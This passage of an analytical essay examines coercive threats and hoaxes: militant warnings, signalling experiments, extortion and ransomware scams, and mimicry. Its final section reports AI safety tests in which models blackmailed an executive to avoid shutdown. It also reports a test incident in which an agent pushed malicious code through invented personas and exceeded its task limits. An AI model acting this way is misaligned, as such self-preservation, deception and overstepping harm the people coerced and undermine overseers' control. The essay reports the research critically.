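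Whether this helps the government depends on how many pranks there are. In the earlier example, an attack is under way 2% of the time and the government responds if it is at least 5% sure. If G is 1 and Y is 0.7, a successful lie is worth 0.3.

| Chance of a prank | Militants with no bomb | Belief in a warning | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Warn falsely | 2% | Ignores it |
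| 35% | Stay quiet | 5.5% | Responds |
| 60% | Stay quiet | 3.3% | Ignores it |

When the chance of a prank is 10%, silence is worth only 0.1, so militants would lie to any government that responded. Warnings then arrive whether or not there is a bomb, so the government learns nothing from them. At 35%, silence is worth more than lying, so only pranksters give false warnings and the government can respond. At 60%, the militants are still truthful, but pranks are so common that the government's belief in a warning drops below the threshold for responding again.

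With these numbers, pranks help only when Y is in a narrow range, between about 0.61 and 1. If Y is above 1, the militants tell the truth without any pranks, and pranks only make their warnings less credible. If Y is below 0.61, the government stops responding before pranks become common enough to make the militants honest.

The model also treats Y as fixed, but pranks may reduce it. A group that gives a false warning can blame a prankster, and people will believe this more readily when pranks are common. Suppose the public blames the militants with probability 1 − ω. Their expected penalty is then (1 − ω)Y, and they stay quiet only if (1 − ω)Y > (1 − ω)G. This reduces to Y > G, so pranks no longer affect their honesty.

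The argument also doesn't apply to extortionists. The militants benefit from a prank call because they want disruption, and the call disrupts the city as much as one of their own would. An extortionist wants money and gains nothing when someone else's hoax empties a building. Hoaxes may still discourage a bluffing extortionist, but only by making targets less willing to pay.

### Noise in theory and in the laboratory

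Economists had already found other cases where noise, meaning anything that can alter a message or stop it arriving, makes messages more informative. They call it separation when different kinds of sender behave differently enough for a receiver to tell them apart, and pooling when all senders behave alike.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender wants the receiver to know about one of two possible situations but not the other. If the pigeon always arrived, its absence would reveal the second situation, so the sender would send it in both and the receiver would learn nothing. Because half the pigeons get lost, a missing pigeon leaves the receiver unsure, and the sender can send one only in the first situation without revealing the second. The paper proves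 a more general version for a biased expert who advises a decision-maker. In the standard form of that problem, a small amount of noise can improve the outcome for almost any degree of bias.

Lost pigeons, which remove true messages, and pranks, which add false ones, are both noise that lets a sender who is tempted to lie give up less by being honest.

Laboratory experiments give this idea mixed support. In *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019), senders learned which of two equally likely situations, s or t, they were in and sent a report to a receiver, who then chose an action. Senders in t had a strong reason to lie, because they earned 10 if the receiver believed an honest report and 80 if the receiver believed they were in s. In some sessions the experimenters changed half of all "s" reports to "t" before delivering them. This made a "t" report ambiguous, and the receiver's best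 reply became a compromise that earned an honest sender in t 130, compared with an average of 105 for lying.

As the theory predicted, the most common behaviour moved toward separation when reports were garbled and toward pooling when they were not. But earnings rose only moderately, because many senders kept pooling even when honesty paid better, and receivers read too much into the reports. On average, receivers earned less than they could have expected to earn by ignoring every report.

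In other experiments, senders pay for their messages, which puts them closer to the position of a group that goes to some trouble to be recognised. *Noisy signaling* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) predicted that when receivers start out sceptical, separation is impossible with little noise but possible with more. The subjects did nearly the opposite, separating when there was little noise and drifting toward pooling as it increased. The paper also predicted that high-quality senders who wanted to stand out would have to spend more as noise increased, and they did spend more.

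In *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2009), 160 people in Bonn played workers and managers over 40 rounds. Workers chose how much effort to put into a test, and managers saw either the exact effort or a figure with random error added, then decided whom to hire. When two thirds of the workers were suitable, random error widened the gap in average effort between suitable and unsuitable workers from about 4 points to 6. When only one third were suitable, the gap was between 7 and 8 points with or without the error.

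Real threats are far rarer than one in three, so the results for sceptical receivers matter most here, and noise did not help them much in either experiment. The subjects played for small sums against changing partners, so they had no reputation to protect, and the noise came from a computer rather than from other people's lies. Militants may behave differently, but these experiments give little reason to expect a flood of hoaxes to make threats more informative.

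Research on sensitive survey questions is just as divided. In a technique called randomised response, researchers add random noise to people's answers so that no single answer is a clear admission. *Eliciting private information with noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) found that this made people more truthful. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that it can backfire, because people with nothing to admit worry that the noise will make them look guilty. In several of the paper's nine experiments, the technique produced less accurate answers than direct questions did.

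*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) models someone who approves or rejects applicants using an imperfect test. If the test is already precise, making it more precise can leave that person worse off, because unqualified applicants can then be more confident that effort will get them through, so more of them make the effort. The problem disappears if the person commits in advance to a high enough standard. For threats, this suggests that once hoaxers learn that targets pay whoever supplies a certain kind of proof, more of them will make the effort to produce it.

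### How the IRA and ETA tried to stand out

Former IRA members told Brown that they worried about pranks. One said that anyone from a drunk to a student under pressure might phone in a bomb warning, and that a prank call while the IRA had a real device in the area could cause "mayhem". The group therefore often gave the same warning through several organisations, such as charities and newsrooms, reasoning that a prankster wouldn't take the trouble. ETA did the same, and its calls also had a distinctive sound that Basque media recognised. This fits the laboratory finding that senders who want to stand out put in more effort as noise increases.

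Passing warnings through other organisations also gave the groups witnesses. Both groups suspected that the police might deliberately ignore a true warning so that the deaths would discredit the bombers. If a newsroom had taken the call, the police could not later deny that there had been one. In the model, this raises Z, the government's political penalty for ignoring a true warning, so the government will respond to warnings it thinks are less likely to be true. A group could therefore offset the effect of pranks without making its warnings more believable.

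The suspicion that the police and army deliberately ignored warnings was probably exaggerated. Warnings could be slow to reach the street, as on Bloody Friday, and one police intelligence veteran told Brown that officers who seemed to be ignoring a bomb often had not yet heard about it. A retired officer has an obvious reason to say this, but none of the former IRA members Brown interviewed could name a warning that either the police or the army had deliberately ignored.

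### What the code words did

In the usual account of the conflict, the IRA solved the problem of pranks with code words. Its leaders gave a secret word to newsrooms and other organisations, and callers used it in their warnings, so the police could respond to those and ignore the rest.

A retired chief superintendent with 31 years' service, however, told Brown that police stations had no list of the code words and that "the presence or absence of a word made no difference to the response." The organisations that took the calls passed on every warning, with or without a code word. At least one newsroom would tell the police that a caller had used a recognised word, but not which word.

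Hoaxers also invented code words. Bomb disposal officer Peter Gurney recalled days with 200 hoax calls in London. He said that at least fifty of them came with an alleged code word and that his side could not tell which were real. If a quarter of hoaxers and every genuine caller gave a code word, hearing one would multiply the odds that the warning was real by only four. On a day with one real warning and 200 hoaxes, that would raise the chance from 0.5% to about 2%. A call with the correct code word was much stronger evidence to an editor who knew the current one, at least until it leaked. One newspaper printed a code word in its report of a bombing at Heathrow airport.

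Dispatchers sometimes told officers that a caller had used a recognised codeword. Officers then assumed that a bomb or an ambush was more likely, and they might search for longer before declaring the warning a hoax.

According to veterans of the Northern Irish police's intelligence branch, however, code words were used mainly in diplomacy. The IRA's leaders were in intermittent contact with the British government about ceasefires and talks, and a code word could show that a new envoy really spoke for them. Attaching the word to warnings also showed that the leaders had authorised the attacks in advance and could presumably stop them.

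It makes sense that the code word changed little for the police, because taking precautions requires less certainty than making concessions. A government considering talks had to be much surer that it was dealing with the people who controlled the bombs, and that the bombing would stop if they reached a deal. Pranksters could cause an evacuation, but they couldn't stop the bombing. However, the evidence that code words served this diplomatic purpose comes from a few former intelligence officers, and the rank-and-file IRA members Brown interviewed described the words simply as a way to prove that a warning was real.

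### Why the IRA issued hoaxes and ETA did not

The IRA made hoax threats of its own. One former member told Brown that issuing three false warnings on the same day as a real bomb would "treble the effect". The group also issued hoaxes without any real bomb, two of which closed English motorways in March and April 1997 and caused £80 million in losses. Later that April, others shut down much of the country's transport, including Heathrow and Gatwick airports. Members called the tactic "the 10p", after the price of a call from a public telephone.

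John O'Hagan, another former member, said that hoaxes "weren't used on a regular basis", but Brown writes elsewhere that the IRA used them extensively in the later years of the conflict. Both may be true if the hoaxes were few but very disruptive. Brown concludes that militants keep their hoaxes just rare enough for the government to go on responding. The government was still responding in 1997, when the transport secretary said after a hoax that he would rather investigate every threat than risk deaths.

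ETA was stricter about hoaxes. It gave misleading warnings to draw police into danger, but according to Antton Etxebeste, a former member, it never gave a warning unconnected to a real attack, because that "would have discredited us". Spanish counterterrorism officials confirmed this to Brown. Their account is stronger evidence than Etxebeste's because they had no reason to flatter ETA.

Etxebeste traced the policy partly to the bombing of the Hipercor supermarket in Barcelona in 1987. ETA had given about forty minutes' warning. By Brown's account, the police responded late, failed to search the car park properly and let shoppers back into the building. The bomb was in the car park, and it killed 21 people. The next day, 750,000 people marched in protest in Barcelona. Spanish courts later found the police civilly responsible for the deaths, but by then the bombing had already damaged ETA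 politically. After the bombing, ETA gave its warnings through other organisations, often several at once, and avoided hoaxes so that the police would have no excuse to doubt a true warning.

In this case, disbelief hurt ETA, which had a real bomb and had told the truth about it, but it hurt the shoppers far more. Etxebeste's claim that the police "set a trap" for ETA shifts the blame from the people who put a bomb under a supermarket. The courts found that the police response was slow and the search careless, both of which could have happened without any such plan.

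Brown argues that the groups behaved differently because ETA had more to lose politically from being caught in a lie, though both could have disrupted transport with a phone call. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two groups, and Brown infers how much ETA had to lose largely from what its members said about their own restraint.

He also takes the interviews as support for his result that pranks keep militants truthful, but they support it only in part. The former militants he quotes say that they wanted the police to believe them when they had a real bomb, not that they held back because pranksters were already causing enough disruption. That is a reason for honesty, and pranks may well have strengthened it, but it works by raising Y, which the model holds constant. The groups also tried to make their warnings distinguishable from pranks. In the model this reduces ω, which makes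 lying more attractive, because a false warning from a recognised caller causes disruption that a prankster could not.

### Whether bluffing ruins credibility

Mahoney (2020), in *Empty Threats*, found that three groups suffered little for bluffing: Boko Haram in Nigeria, Jamaat-ul-Ahrar in Pakistan and the Real IRA, which split from the IRA and rejected the peace process. This suggests that credibility is less fragile than Etxebeste thought. Earlier research had also suggested that empty threats against civilians would make a group look weak and unreliable. The three groups bluffed for several purposes, including to outdo rival factions, wreck peace settlements and frighten civilians.

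A group needs more credibility to win a concession than to achieve any of those purposes. If it has bluffed too often, it may miss out on a deal it would otherwise have been offered. Researchers would find such a missed offer very hard to observe.

How much a false threat harms the group that makes it also depends on the kind of threat. *Force of Words*, a later article by Brown, divides the IRA's threats into four kinds. Warnings and hoaxes concern violence supposedly about to happen, while pledges and bluffs concern later violence. A hoax about a bomb in a station is exposed within hours. A vague bluff about future attacks may never be exposed, because the group can always say that it is waiting. If bluffs do a group little harm, that is therefore weak evidence that hoaxes do equally little.

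Groups like these have also carried out real attacks. If a group carries out one threat in five, a target that knows this should give its next threat about a 20% chance of being real, ten times the level needed for payment in the earlier example. Such a group can bluff often before anyone can safely ignore it. Targets can judge an anonymous sender only by the record of anonymous senders in general, who rarely carry out their threats.

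Even so, many armed groups never hoax, and those that do hoax only some of the time. In *Fake Terrorism*, her doctoral dissertation at Carleton University, Tishler used databases of terrorist incidents to find out what distinguishes the groups that hoax. She found five broad classes of them, which differed in motive, structure and the kind of campaign they were fighting. An assessor can't rule out a hoax just because a group is capable of real attacks.

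Tishler then tested her findings on a Canadian database with fuller coverage. Roughly the same conditions separated hoaxers from other groups, but the comparison showed that the international databases under-report hoaxes. Under-reporting can make a group's warnings look more reliable than they are. If a group has carried out ten real attacks after warnings and has ten recorded hoaxes, half its warnings seem to have been true. If another ten hoaxes went unrecorded, the true share is a third.

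Tishler also traced the order of events in the campaign of the Front de libération du Québec, a separatist group and the most prolific in the Canadian data, and found that it fitted several explanations of why a group would hoax. She concludes that such data can't establish why a group hoaxed, because one hoax may serve several purposes and different purposes can lead to the same hoax. Claims that pranks made the IRA or ETA more honest call for the same caution, since a group that wants to avoid killing civilians, keep its supporters and negotiate with a government has other reasons to tell the truth.

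Those reasons came largely from the groups' circumstances. In Brown's database of more than 3,800 bombings by 37 groups, groups were more likely to give warnings if they held no territory and had no foreign state behind them, which left them dependent on local people for shelter and money. They wanted evacuations as well as political concessions, and they expected to make many more calls. An extortionist making a single demand has no supporters to offend and no future warnings that need to be believed, so lying does them almost no political damage, and pranks can't increase that damage enough to ensure honesty.

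A newcomer could not make its threats credible just by adopting code words as the IRA had. The people who knew the IRA's code words took them seriously because bombs had gone off after earlier calls that used them. A code word from an unknown sender can show at most that two messages came from the same source.

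## Who sends the hoaxes and when they stop

The examples so far have fixed the number of hoaxes in advance. In practice, people decide whether to send another partly by looking at what earlier ones achieved. Payments and street closures attract hoaxes from people who want money or enjoy getting streets closed. A coercer that proves it is dangerous makes payments and closures more likely, so a real threat can lead to hoaxes that later make it harder to pick out.

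### What a hoaxer needs to break even

A hoaxer who wants money has a reason to keep sending threats as long as

chance that a recipient pays × demand > cost of one message

If a hoaxer demands $5,000 and each email costs one cent to send, the hoaxer breaks even when one recipient in 500,000 pays. Ten million emails would cost $100,000, which 20 payments would cover.

Hoaxes that are cheap to send can therefore continue long after almost everyone has stopped believing them. In the earlier payment example, a careful target refuses once there are more than 50 threats. If every target were that careful, hoaxing for money would become unprofitable at about that point. But some recipients are unusually frightened or have never heard of such emails, and the senders need very few of them to pay.

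If hoaxers keep joining in until they only just break even, about one recipient in 500,000 pays. A real coercer whose message looks like the hoaxes has no better chance of being paid, because its target can't tell the difference. A coercer with one bomb can't make up for those odds by writing to millions of people, as a hoaxer can.

Even a small risk of arrest can add far more to a hoaxer's costs than sending the email does. If each message carries a one in 100,000 chance of an arrest that the hoaxer would pay $50,000 to avoid, that risk adds 50 cents per message. The total cost is then 51 cents, and the hoaxer needs about one recipient in 10,000 to pay. The bomb emails of December 2018 collected almost nothing and seem to have failed even if the risk of arrest is ignored.

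### Pranksters and political hoaxers

Pranksters want a reaction, and a precaution such as a search gives them one. In the payment example, targets keep searching until there are 800 threats, so pranksters have a reason to continue long after hoaxers who want money should have lost interest. Their hoaxes can lower belief in threats far below the level at which anyone makes a concession. Refusing to pay does nothing to discourage pranksters, but a less dramatic police response might.

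Some political hoaxers can succeed even when their targets doubt the threat. In October and November 2001, Clayton Waagner, an American anti-abortion extremist, posted more than 500 letters containing harmless powder to clinics. He wanted to frighten the staff and disrupt their work, and a clinic that strongly suspected a hoax might still have had to close while somebody tested the powder. A hoaxer like this stops when police catch him, as they caught Waagner that December, or when he no longer cares about the cause, regardless of how many targets pay.

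An assessor who wants fewer hoaxes needs to know who is sending them. A public promise never to pay should reduce extortion emails, at least from senders who believe it, but should not change the number of school bomb threats.

### The Armada Collective

In March 2016, online businesses began to receive emails from a group calling itself the Armada Collective. The group threatened distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, and demanded between 10 and 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000. More than 100 existing and prospective customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from such attacks, reported the emails. *Empty DDoS Threats* (Prince, 2016) reported that neither Cloudflare nor the other protection companies it consulted had found any attack on a recipient of the emails.

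Nearly all the recipients Cloudflare knew of had refused to pay, but an analyst at Chainalysis, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency, found that victims had sent the group more than $100,000. Prince elsewhere puts the total at "hundreds of thousands". At the prices demanded, between five and 22 full payments would add up to $100,000, and the senders had almost no costs.

The hoaxers also used the name of a group that had carried out real attacks, the Armada Collective. Cloudflare suspected that the original group was the same gang as DD4BC, which carried out 141 attacks between September 2014 and August 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *Empty DDoS Threats*. The original group went silent in November 2015, and police arrested alleged members of DD4BC two months later. The hoax emails invited recipients to search for the name online, where they would presumably have found reports of the old attacks.

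The hoaxers asked several victims to send the same amount to the same Bitcoin address, so they couldn't tell who had paid. Someone who intended to attack only those who refused would need to know that. A reused address is therefore good evidence of a hoax, but not conclusive. KryBit, a working ransomware gang, also reused its Bitcoin addresses in 2026, but it negotiated with its victims individually and could presumably match payments to them in other ways.

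Prince hoped that his article would appear near the top of the search results, and it did. Paine reports in *Lizard Squad Ransom Threats* that the threats under that name stopped within days. Exposure had made the name useless, but the senders could easily adopt another. Before the week was out, Cloudflare customers were receiving very similar emails signed "Lizard Squad", again with a single Bitcoin address. The senders had sent at least 500 of them, and again Cloudflare saw no attacks.

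### What impostors do to extortionists who can attack

The original Armada Collective usually launched a small attack before it sent its demand. Such an attack is strong evidence that a threat is real, and it is too expensive for most hoaxers. If it cost $50 per target, a hoaxer demanding $5,000 would need one target in 100 to pay to break even, instead of one in 500,000 without the attack.

When impostors are common, extortionists who can attack have more reason to give demonstrations like this. In Smith and Varese's model of protection rackets, the real mafiosi build a reputation and stay ready to use violence. *Simulating the Mafia* (2008), a summary by the psychology blog Mind Hacks, describes the result as violence that neither side can control. Impostors may therefore make extortion both less profitable and more violent. This is a model's prediction, and the Armada Collective case can't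 confirm it because the real gang had gone quiet before its imitators appeared.

The damage also depends on what the impostors do after they make a demand. A company that ignored the false Armada Collective was not attacked, so it learned that threats under that name were empty. A company that paid was not attacked either, which must have looked like a promise kept. These impostors weakened belief in the threat but not the belief that paying works. The reverse can happen with stolen files. If a second gang demands money for files that a victim has already paid to have deleted, the victim has no doubt that the danger is real but will be much less willing to pay again.

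### Poisonous animals and their imitators

Biologists have studied a similar problem for more than a century. Many poisonous or venomous animals have bright colours that warn predators to stay away. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species evolves the same colours. The dangerous species is called the "model" and the harmless one the "mimic". A predator that backs away is like a target that makes a concession.

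Let p be the chance that a brightly coloured animal is dangerous, b the value of the meal if it is harmless, and h the harm to the predator if it is not. Attacking is worthwhile when (1 − p)b is greater than ph, which rearranges to

p < b / (b + h)

Warning colours stop working when mimics become too common, but that takes many more mimics if the poison is severe. If the harm is nine times the value of the meal, the predator should attack when fewer than one in ten of the animals with these colours is dangerous, which means there are more than nine mimics for each model. If the harm is 99 times the value, the colours protect both species until there are more than 99 mimics for each model.

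In *Mimicry on the edge*, Harper and Pfennig (2007) tested part of this in the south-eastern United States, where the harmless scarlet kingsnake resembles the highly venomous eastern coral snake. Coral snakes are fairly common in Florida and very rare in North Carolina. The researchers put out 600 Plasticine snakes, half in each state. One third closely matched a coral snake, one third were poorer copies with too much red and too little black, and one third were plain brown. After four weeks they checked the models for tooth marks from bears, foxes and other carnivores.

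In North Carolina, where the real danger was rare, predators attacked 21 replicas. The good copies received an average of 12.5% of the attacks at each site, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The poor copies received 41% and the brown ones 47%, neither clearly different from chance. Only a close resemblance gave protection there, which suggests that crude hoaxes should lose their effect first as real threats become a smaller share of the total.

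The Florida half of the experiment provides much weaker evidence. The theory predicts that predators there avoid good and poor copies alike. They attacked the two equally often, but attacked only nine replicas in all, at four of the ten sites, too few for a proper test. The published averages also imply that none of the nine was brown, whereas predators that avoided coral snake colours should have preferred the brown ones. An earlier experiment found a clearer contrast. In Arizona, kingsnake replicas received about 13% of attacks where coral snakes live and about 50% outside their range, according to Endeavors, a research magazine at the University of North Carolina.

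The evidence that severity matters is less direct. Pfennig (2016) discusses a survey of snakes across the Americas that found up to six times as many mimic species as coral snake species in one place. He suggests that a coral snake's bite is so harmful that predators avoid anything similar, even when coral snakes are rare. But the survey counted species, and a predator's risk depends on how many individual snakes of each kind it meets.

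Biologists also disagree about whether the ratio is the right measure. In the simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, protection depended on the absolute number of models, and extra mimics often did the models no harm. Experiments that found such harm usually held the total number of prey constant, so adding mimics meant removing models. A flood of hoaxes doesn't remove any real threats, so if targets respond mainly to how often real attacks happen, hoaxes may do a coercer less damage than the ratio suggests.

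Predators can also check prey before eating it. Birds sometimes taste an insect and spit it out, and *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* reports that they do this most when mimics are neither rare nor very common. Assessors have a similar reason to check mainly the doubtful threats, since a check is least likely to change a decision when nearly all threats are real or nearly all are empty.

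Severity protects coral snakes, but that is a poor guide to how targets should treat catastrophic threats. A predator that leaves a coral snake alone is safe from it, but a target that pays may not be safe. Unlike a kingsnake, a hoaxer can claim to be as dangerous as it likes. Hoaxers also adapt much faster than snakes, as the false Armada Collective did in less than a week.

### Invented data breaches

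Ransomware gangs break into computer systems and lock the files, steal them, or both. They demand money for a key to unlock the files or a promise not to publish them. Many gangs run websites that name victims who have not paid. In late January 2026, a new group called 0APT put up such a site and listed more than 200 victims in about a week.

GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026) concluded that the list mixed invented company names with real organisations that nobody had breached. At least two of the real ones carried out in-depth reviews and found no intrusion. The site seemed to offer huge stolen files, but according to researchers GuidePoint cites, it was probably sending random data. Random data looks like an encrypted file, and an analyst could spend days downloading it. Anyone can type a company's name into a list, but the company may have to investigate its whole network to be sure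 the claim is false.

Hoaxers may make money from other criminals as well as from frightened victims. 0APT at first charged other criminals a "security bond" of one Bitcoin to join its operation. In 2024 a similar group, Mogilevich, admitted that it had made up its victims and claimed to have cheated would-be partners out of at least $85,000. The break-even condition for such hoaxers has to include this income, and they might continue even if no target ever paid.

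In April 2026, 0APT published internal data from KryBit, a gang with real victims. KryBit retaliated by taking over 0APT's site and publishing 0APT's records, which confirmed that 0APT's original victims were fabricated, according to Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026). KryBit was responding to the leak rather than to 0APT's false claims.

KryBit had about 20 victims and demanded $40,000 to $100,000 from each, yet its records showed no payments. It had been operating for only a few weeks, so the lack of payments is weak evidence about whether false claims had hurt it. 0APT also turned out to have working ransomware, and a Halcyon executive told CyberScoop that it was not bluffing about its technical capabilities. An assessor who has caught a group inventing past attacks can't assume that it is unable to carry out a real one later.

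### Why fewer ransomware victims pay

Most measures show a sharp fall in the share of ransomware victims who pay. The longest recent series comes from Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, and appears in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a report by its parent company, Veeam. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) gives figures from 29 negotiations that GuidePoint handled. Chainalysis estimates the rate from cryptocurrency payments, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists those estimates by year. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) counts only victims whose files the attackers encrypted.

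| Cases | Earlier share who paid | Recent share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware's clients (Veeam) | 28% in early 2024, 36% that spring | 19% in spring 2026 |
| GuidePoint's negotiations (Hinton) | 50% in summer 2025 | just under 21% in summer 2026 |
| Chainalysis estimates (Computing) | 63.8% in 2024 | 28.8% in 2025 |
| Victims with encrypted files (Sophos) | about 50% (four-year average) | 48% in 2026 |

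Coveware's measured payment rate rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment, according to its *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

There is little evidence that hoaxes caused the fall in payment rates. False claims can make the rates look lower than they are if researchers count invented victims as victims who refused to pay. Chainalysis' rate may have this problem, since it reportedly measures payments against claimed attacks. But more than half of the claims in 2025 would have had to be false to produce the whole drop from 63.8% to 28.8%. Coveware's figures come from victims it worked with directly, so invented companies can't have lowered them.

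Coveware attributes the fall mainly to doubt that paying works. A victim can test a decryption key at once, but nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. Many advisers once recommended paying LockBit, a leading gang, because it had a financial interest in keeping its word. In 2024 police found that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete (Coveware, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026). In June 2026 another gang stole customer data from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid for its deletion, but a separate criminal group had samples of it, which left the customers open to further demands. Later that year a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's chat logs identified several victims who had paid to keep their names secret.

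Among Coveware's clients who had lost data but could still use their systems, only 15% paid in spring 2026. That fits Coveware's explanation, as does the nearly unchanged payment rate Sophos found among victims with encrypted files. Coveware has long advised against paying, and Veeam sells backup software, so both companies have an interest in this explanation. Victims who can restore their files from backups also have less need to pay, whatever they think of the gang.

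A long record of real attacks has not prevented the decline either. The gang CL0P stole data from more than 100 organisations in its first mass theft, in 2021, and Coveware estimates that close to 25% of them paid. By the end of 2025, CL0P had carried out five such campaigns, so its threats were very believable. Coveware titled its account of the fifth *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026).

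Impostors could still make victims more doubtful about paying. Veeam's report warns that others can use a gang's name, and that extortionists working alone or in very small groups, who made up 17% of Coveware's cases in spring 2026, have little past behaviour to judge them by. A good reputation helps a gang less if its victims can't be sure they are dealing with that gang.

Lower payment rates have not reduced the number of attacks. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more gangs were active in the third quarter of 2026 and that ransomware sites and other sources listed a record 2,830 victims. The break-even condition helps to explain this. About six of GuidePoint's 29 clients paid an average of $321,000, or about $66,000 for every case it negotiated. GuidePoint's cases tend to be severe, but even a small fraction of that sum would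 pay for a great many attempts. Total payments hardly fell in 2025. *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, from The Record, reports that Chainalysis had traced about $820 million and expected the figure to reach $900 million, compared with $892 million for 2024.

### Hoaxes after the anthrax letters

People were sending anthrax hoaxes, including the one to NBC, before the public knew of any real attack. But in all of 2000, the FBI dealt with about 250 reports involving biological, chemical and similar weapons, or fewer than one a day.

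News of the first anthrax case broke on 4 October 2001. On 16 October the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, said the bureau had responded to more than 2,300 incidents involving suspected anthrax or other dangerous substances since the start of the month, or more than 140 a day. By early November the bureau had responded to about 7,000 suspicious letters since mid-September, an FBI official told a Senate subcommittee.

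Many of these reports came from honest people who had found spilled powder, so the number of hoaxes was smaller. It was still large, since Waagner alone sent more than 500. People now knew from the real letters that an envelope of powder could kill, so a hoaxer could cause far more alarm with flour than before.

Investigators eventually recovered four letters that contained anthrax, about one for every 1,750 of the 7,000 suspicious ones. The attacks had made it much easier to believe that somebody was mailing anthrax, but it was still not easy to believe any particular letter. If a coercer had enclosed real anthrax with a demand for money that November, the target would have needed a laboratory result to distinguish that letter from thousands of others.

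## When the coercer is an autonomous AI

The coercers described so far were people, but AI systems have made coercive threats too. Most known examples come from tests that researchers designed to provoke such threats. Outside tests, at least one criminal has used an AI agent to carry out an extortion attack, and at least one agent has tried to coerce a man who rejected its work. The tests show that some models are capable of blackmail, but they are poor evidence of how often agents attempt it in ordinary use.

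### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

*Agentic misalignment* describes the best-known experiments, from 2025. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave each model they tested the role of "Alex", an agent that handled email for a fictional company. The model read in the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4 threatened to tell his wife and superiors unless he cancelled the "5pm wipe".

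The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. In the main version, the model had instructions to serve American interests, and the company planned to replace it with a system with opposite goals. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. When the researchers removed the conflict over goals but kept the planned replacement, Opus 4's rate fell only to 86%, while GPT-4.1's fell to about zero. When they removed both, no model blackmailed anyone.

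The scenario left the models no good options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody above him could be reached. The researchers had also revised the text repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use.

When the researchers told Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. This is evidence against the possibility that the models were simply playing along with an obvious fiction. It is suggestive at most because, as Anthropic points out, what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

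Even many hoaxes from strangers would hardly have made this threat less believable, because the executive knew about his affair and the message proved that the sender knew too. He had more reason to doubt that the model would keep quiet if he gave in. He could also have switched it off at once, which would have stopped it from sending anything more.

Some models disclosed the damaging information instead of threatening to. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed it to the executive's wife, posing as an automated security system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once sent it to every employee. An agent that does this gives up its leverage, because it has nothing left to withhold.

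### What later models did

An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, but better training was much more effective. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem mainly to the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat and included almost no examples of a model using tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from general text about how AIs behave, much of it probably science fiction.

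The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar situations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail scenario, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the best of these.

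Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. That is progress, but a perfect score on a known test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios much like the test, still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

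Anthropic's methods also don't protect anyone from other developers' models. *From 8B to Frontier*, which extends the blackmail test to 22 models, reports that permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of one small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%. Many people can run a model of that size on their own computers, where no developer monitors it.

### The fake accounts of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It left their internet access on and had their safeguards against hacking switched off to test their full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took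 two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

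On AISI's account, this was deception rather than coercion, since the invented people urged approval and did not threaten anyone. It matters here because a model made up several senders without being told to, and an agent that does this could also send hoaxes. The test conditions probably contributed to the behavior. In some runs, an error in the task made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules, although it also broke them in runs without that error.

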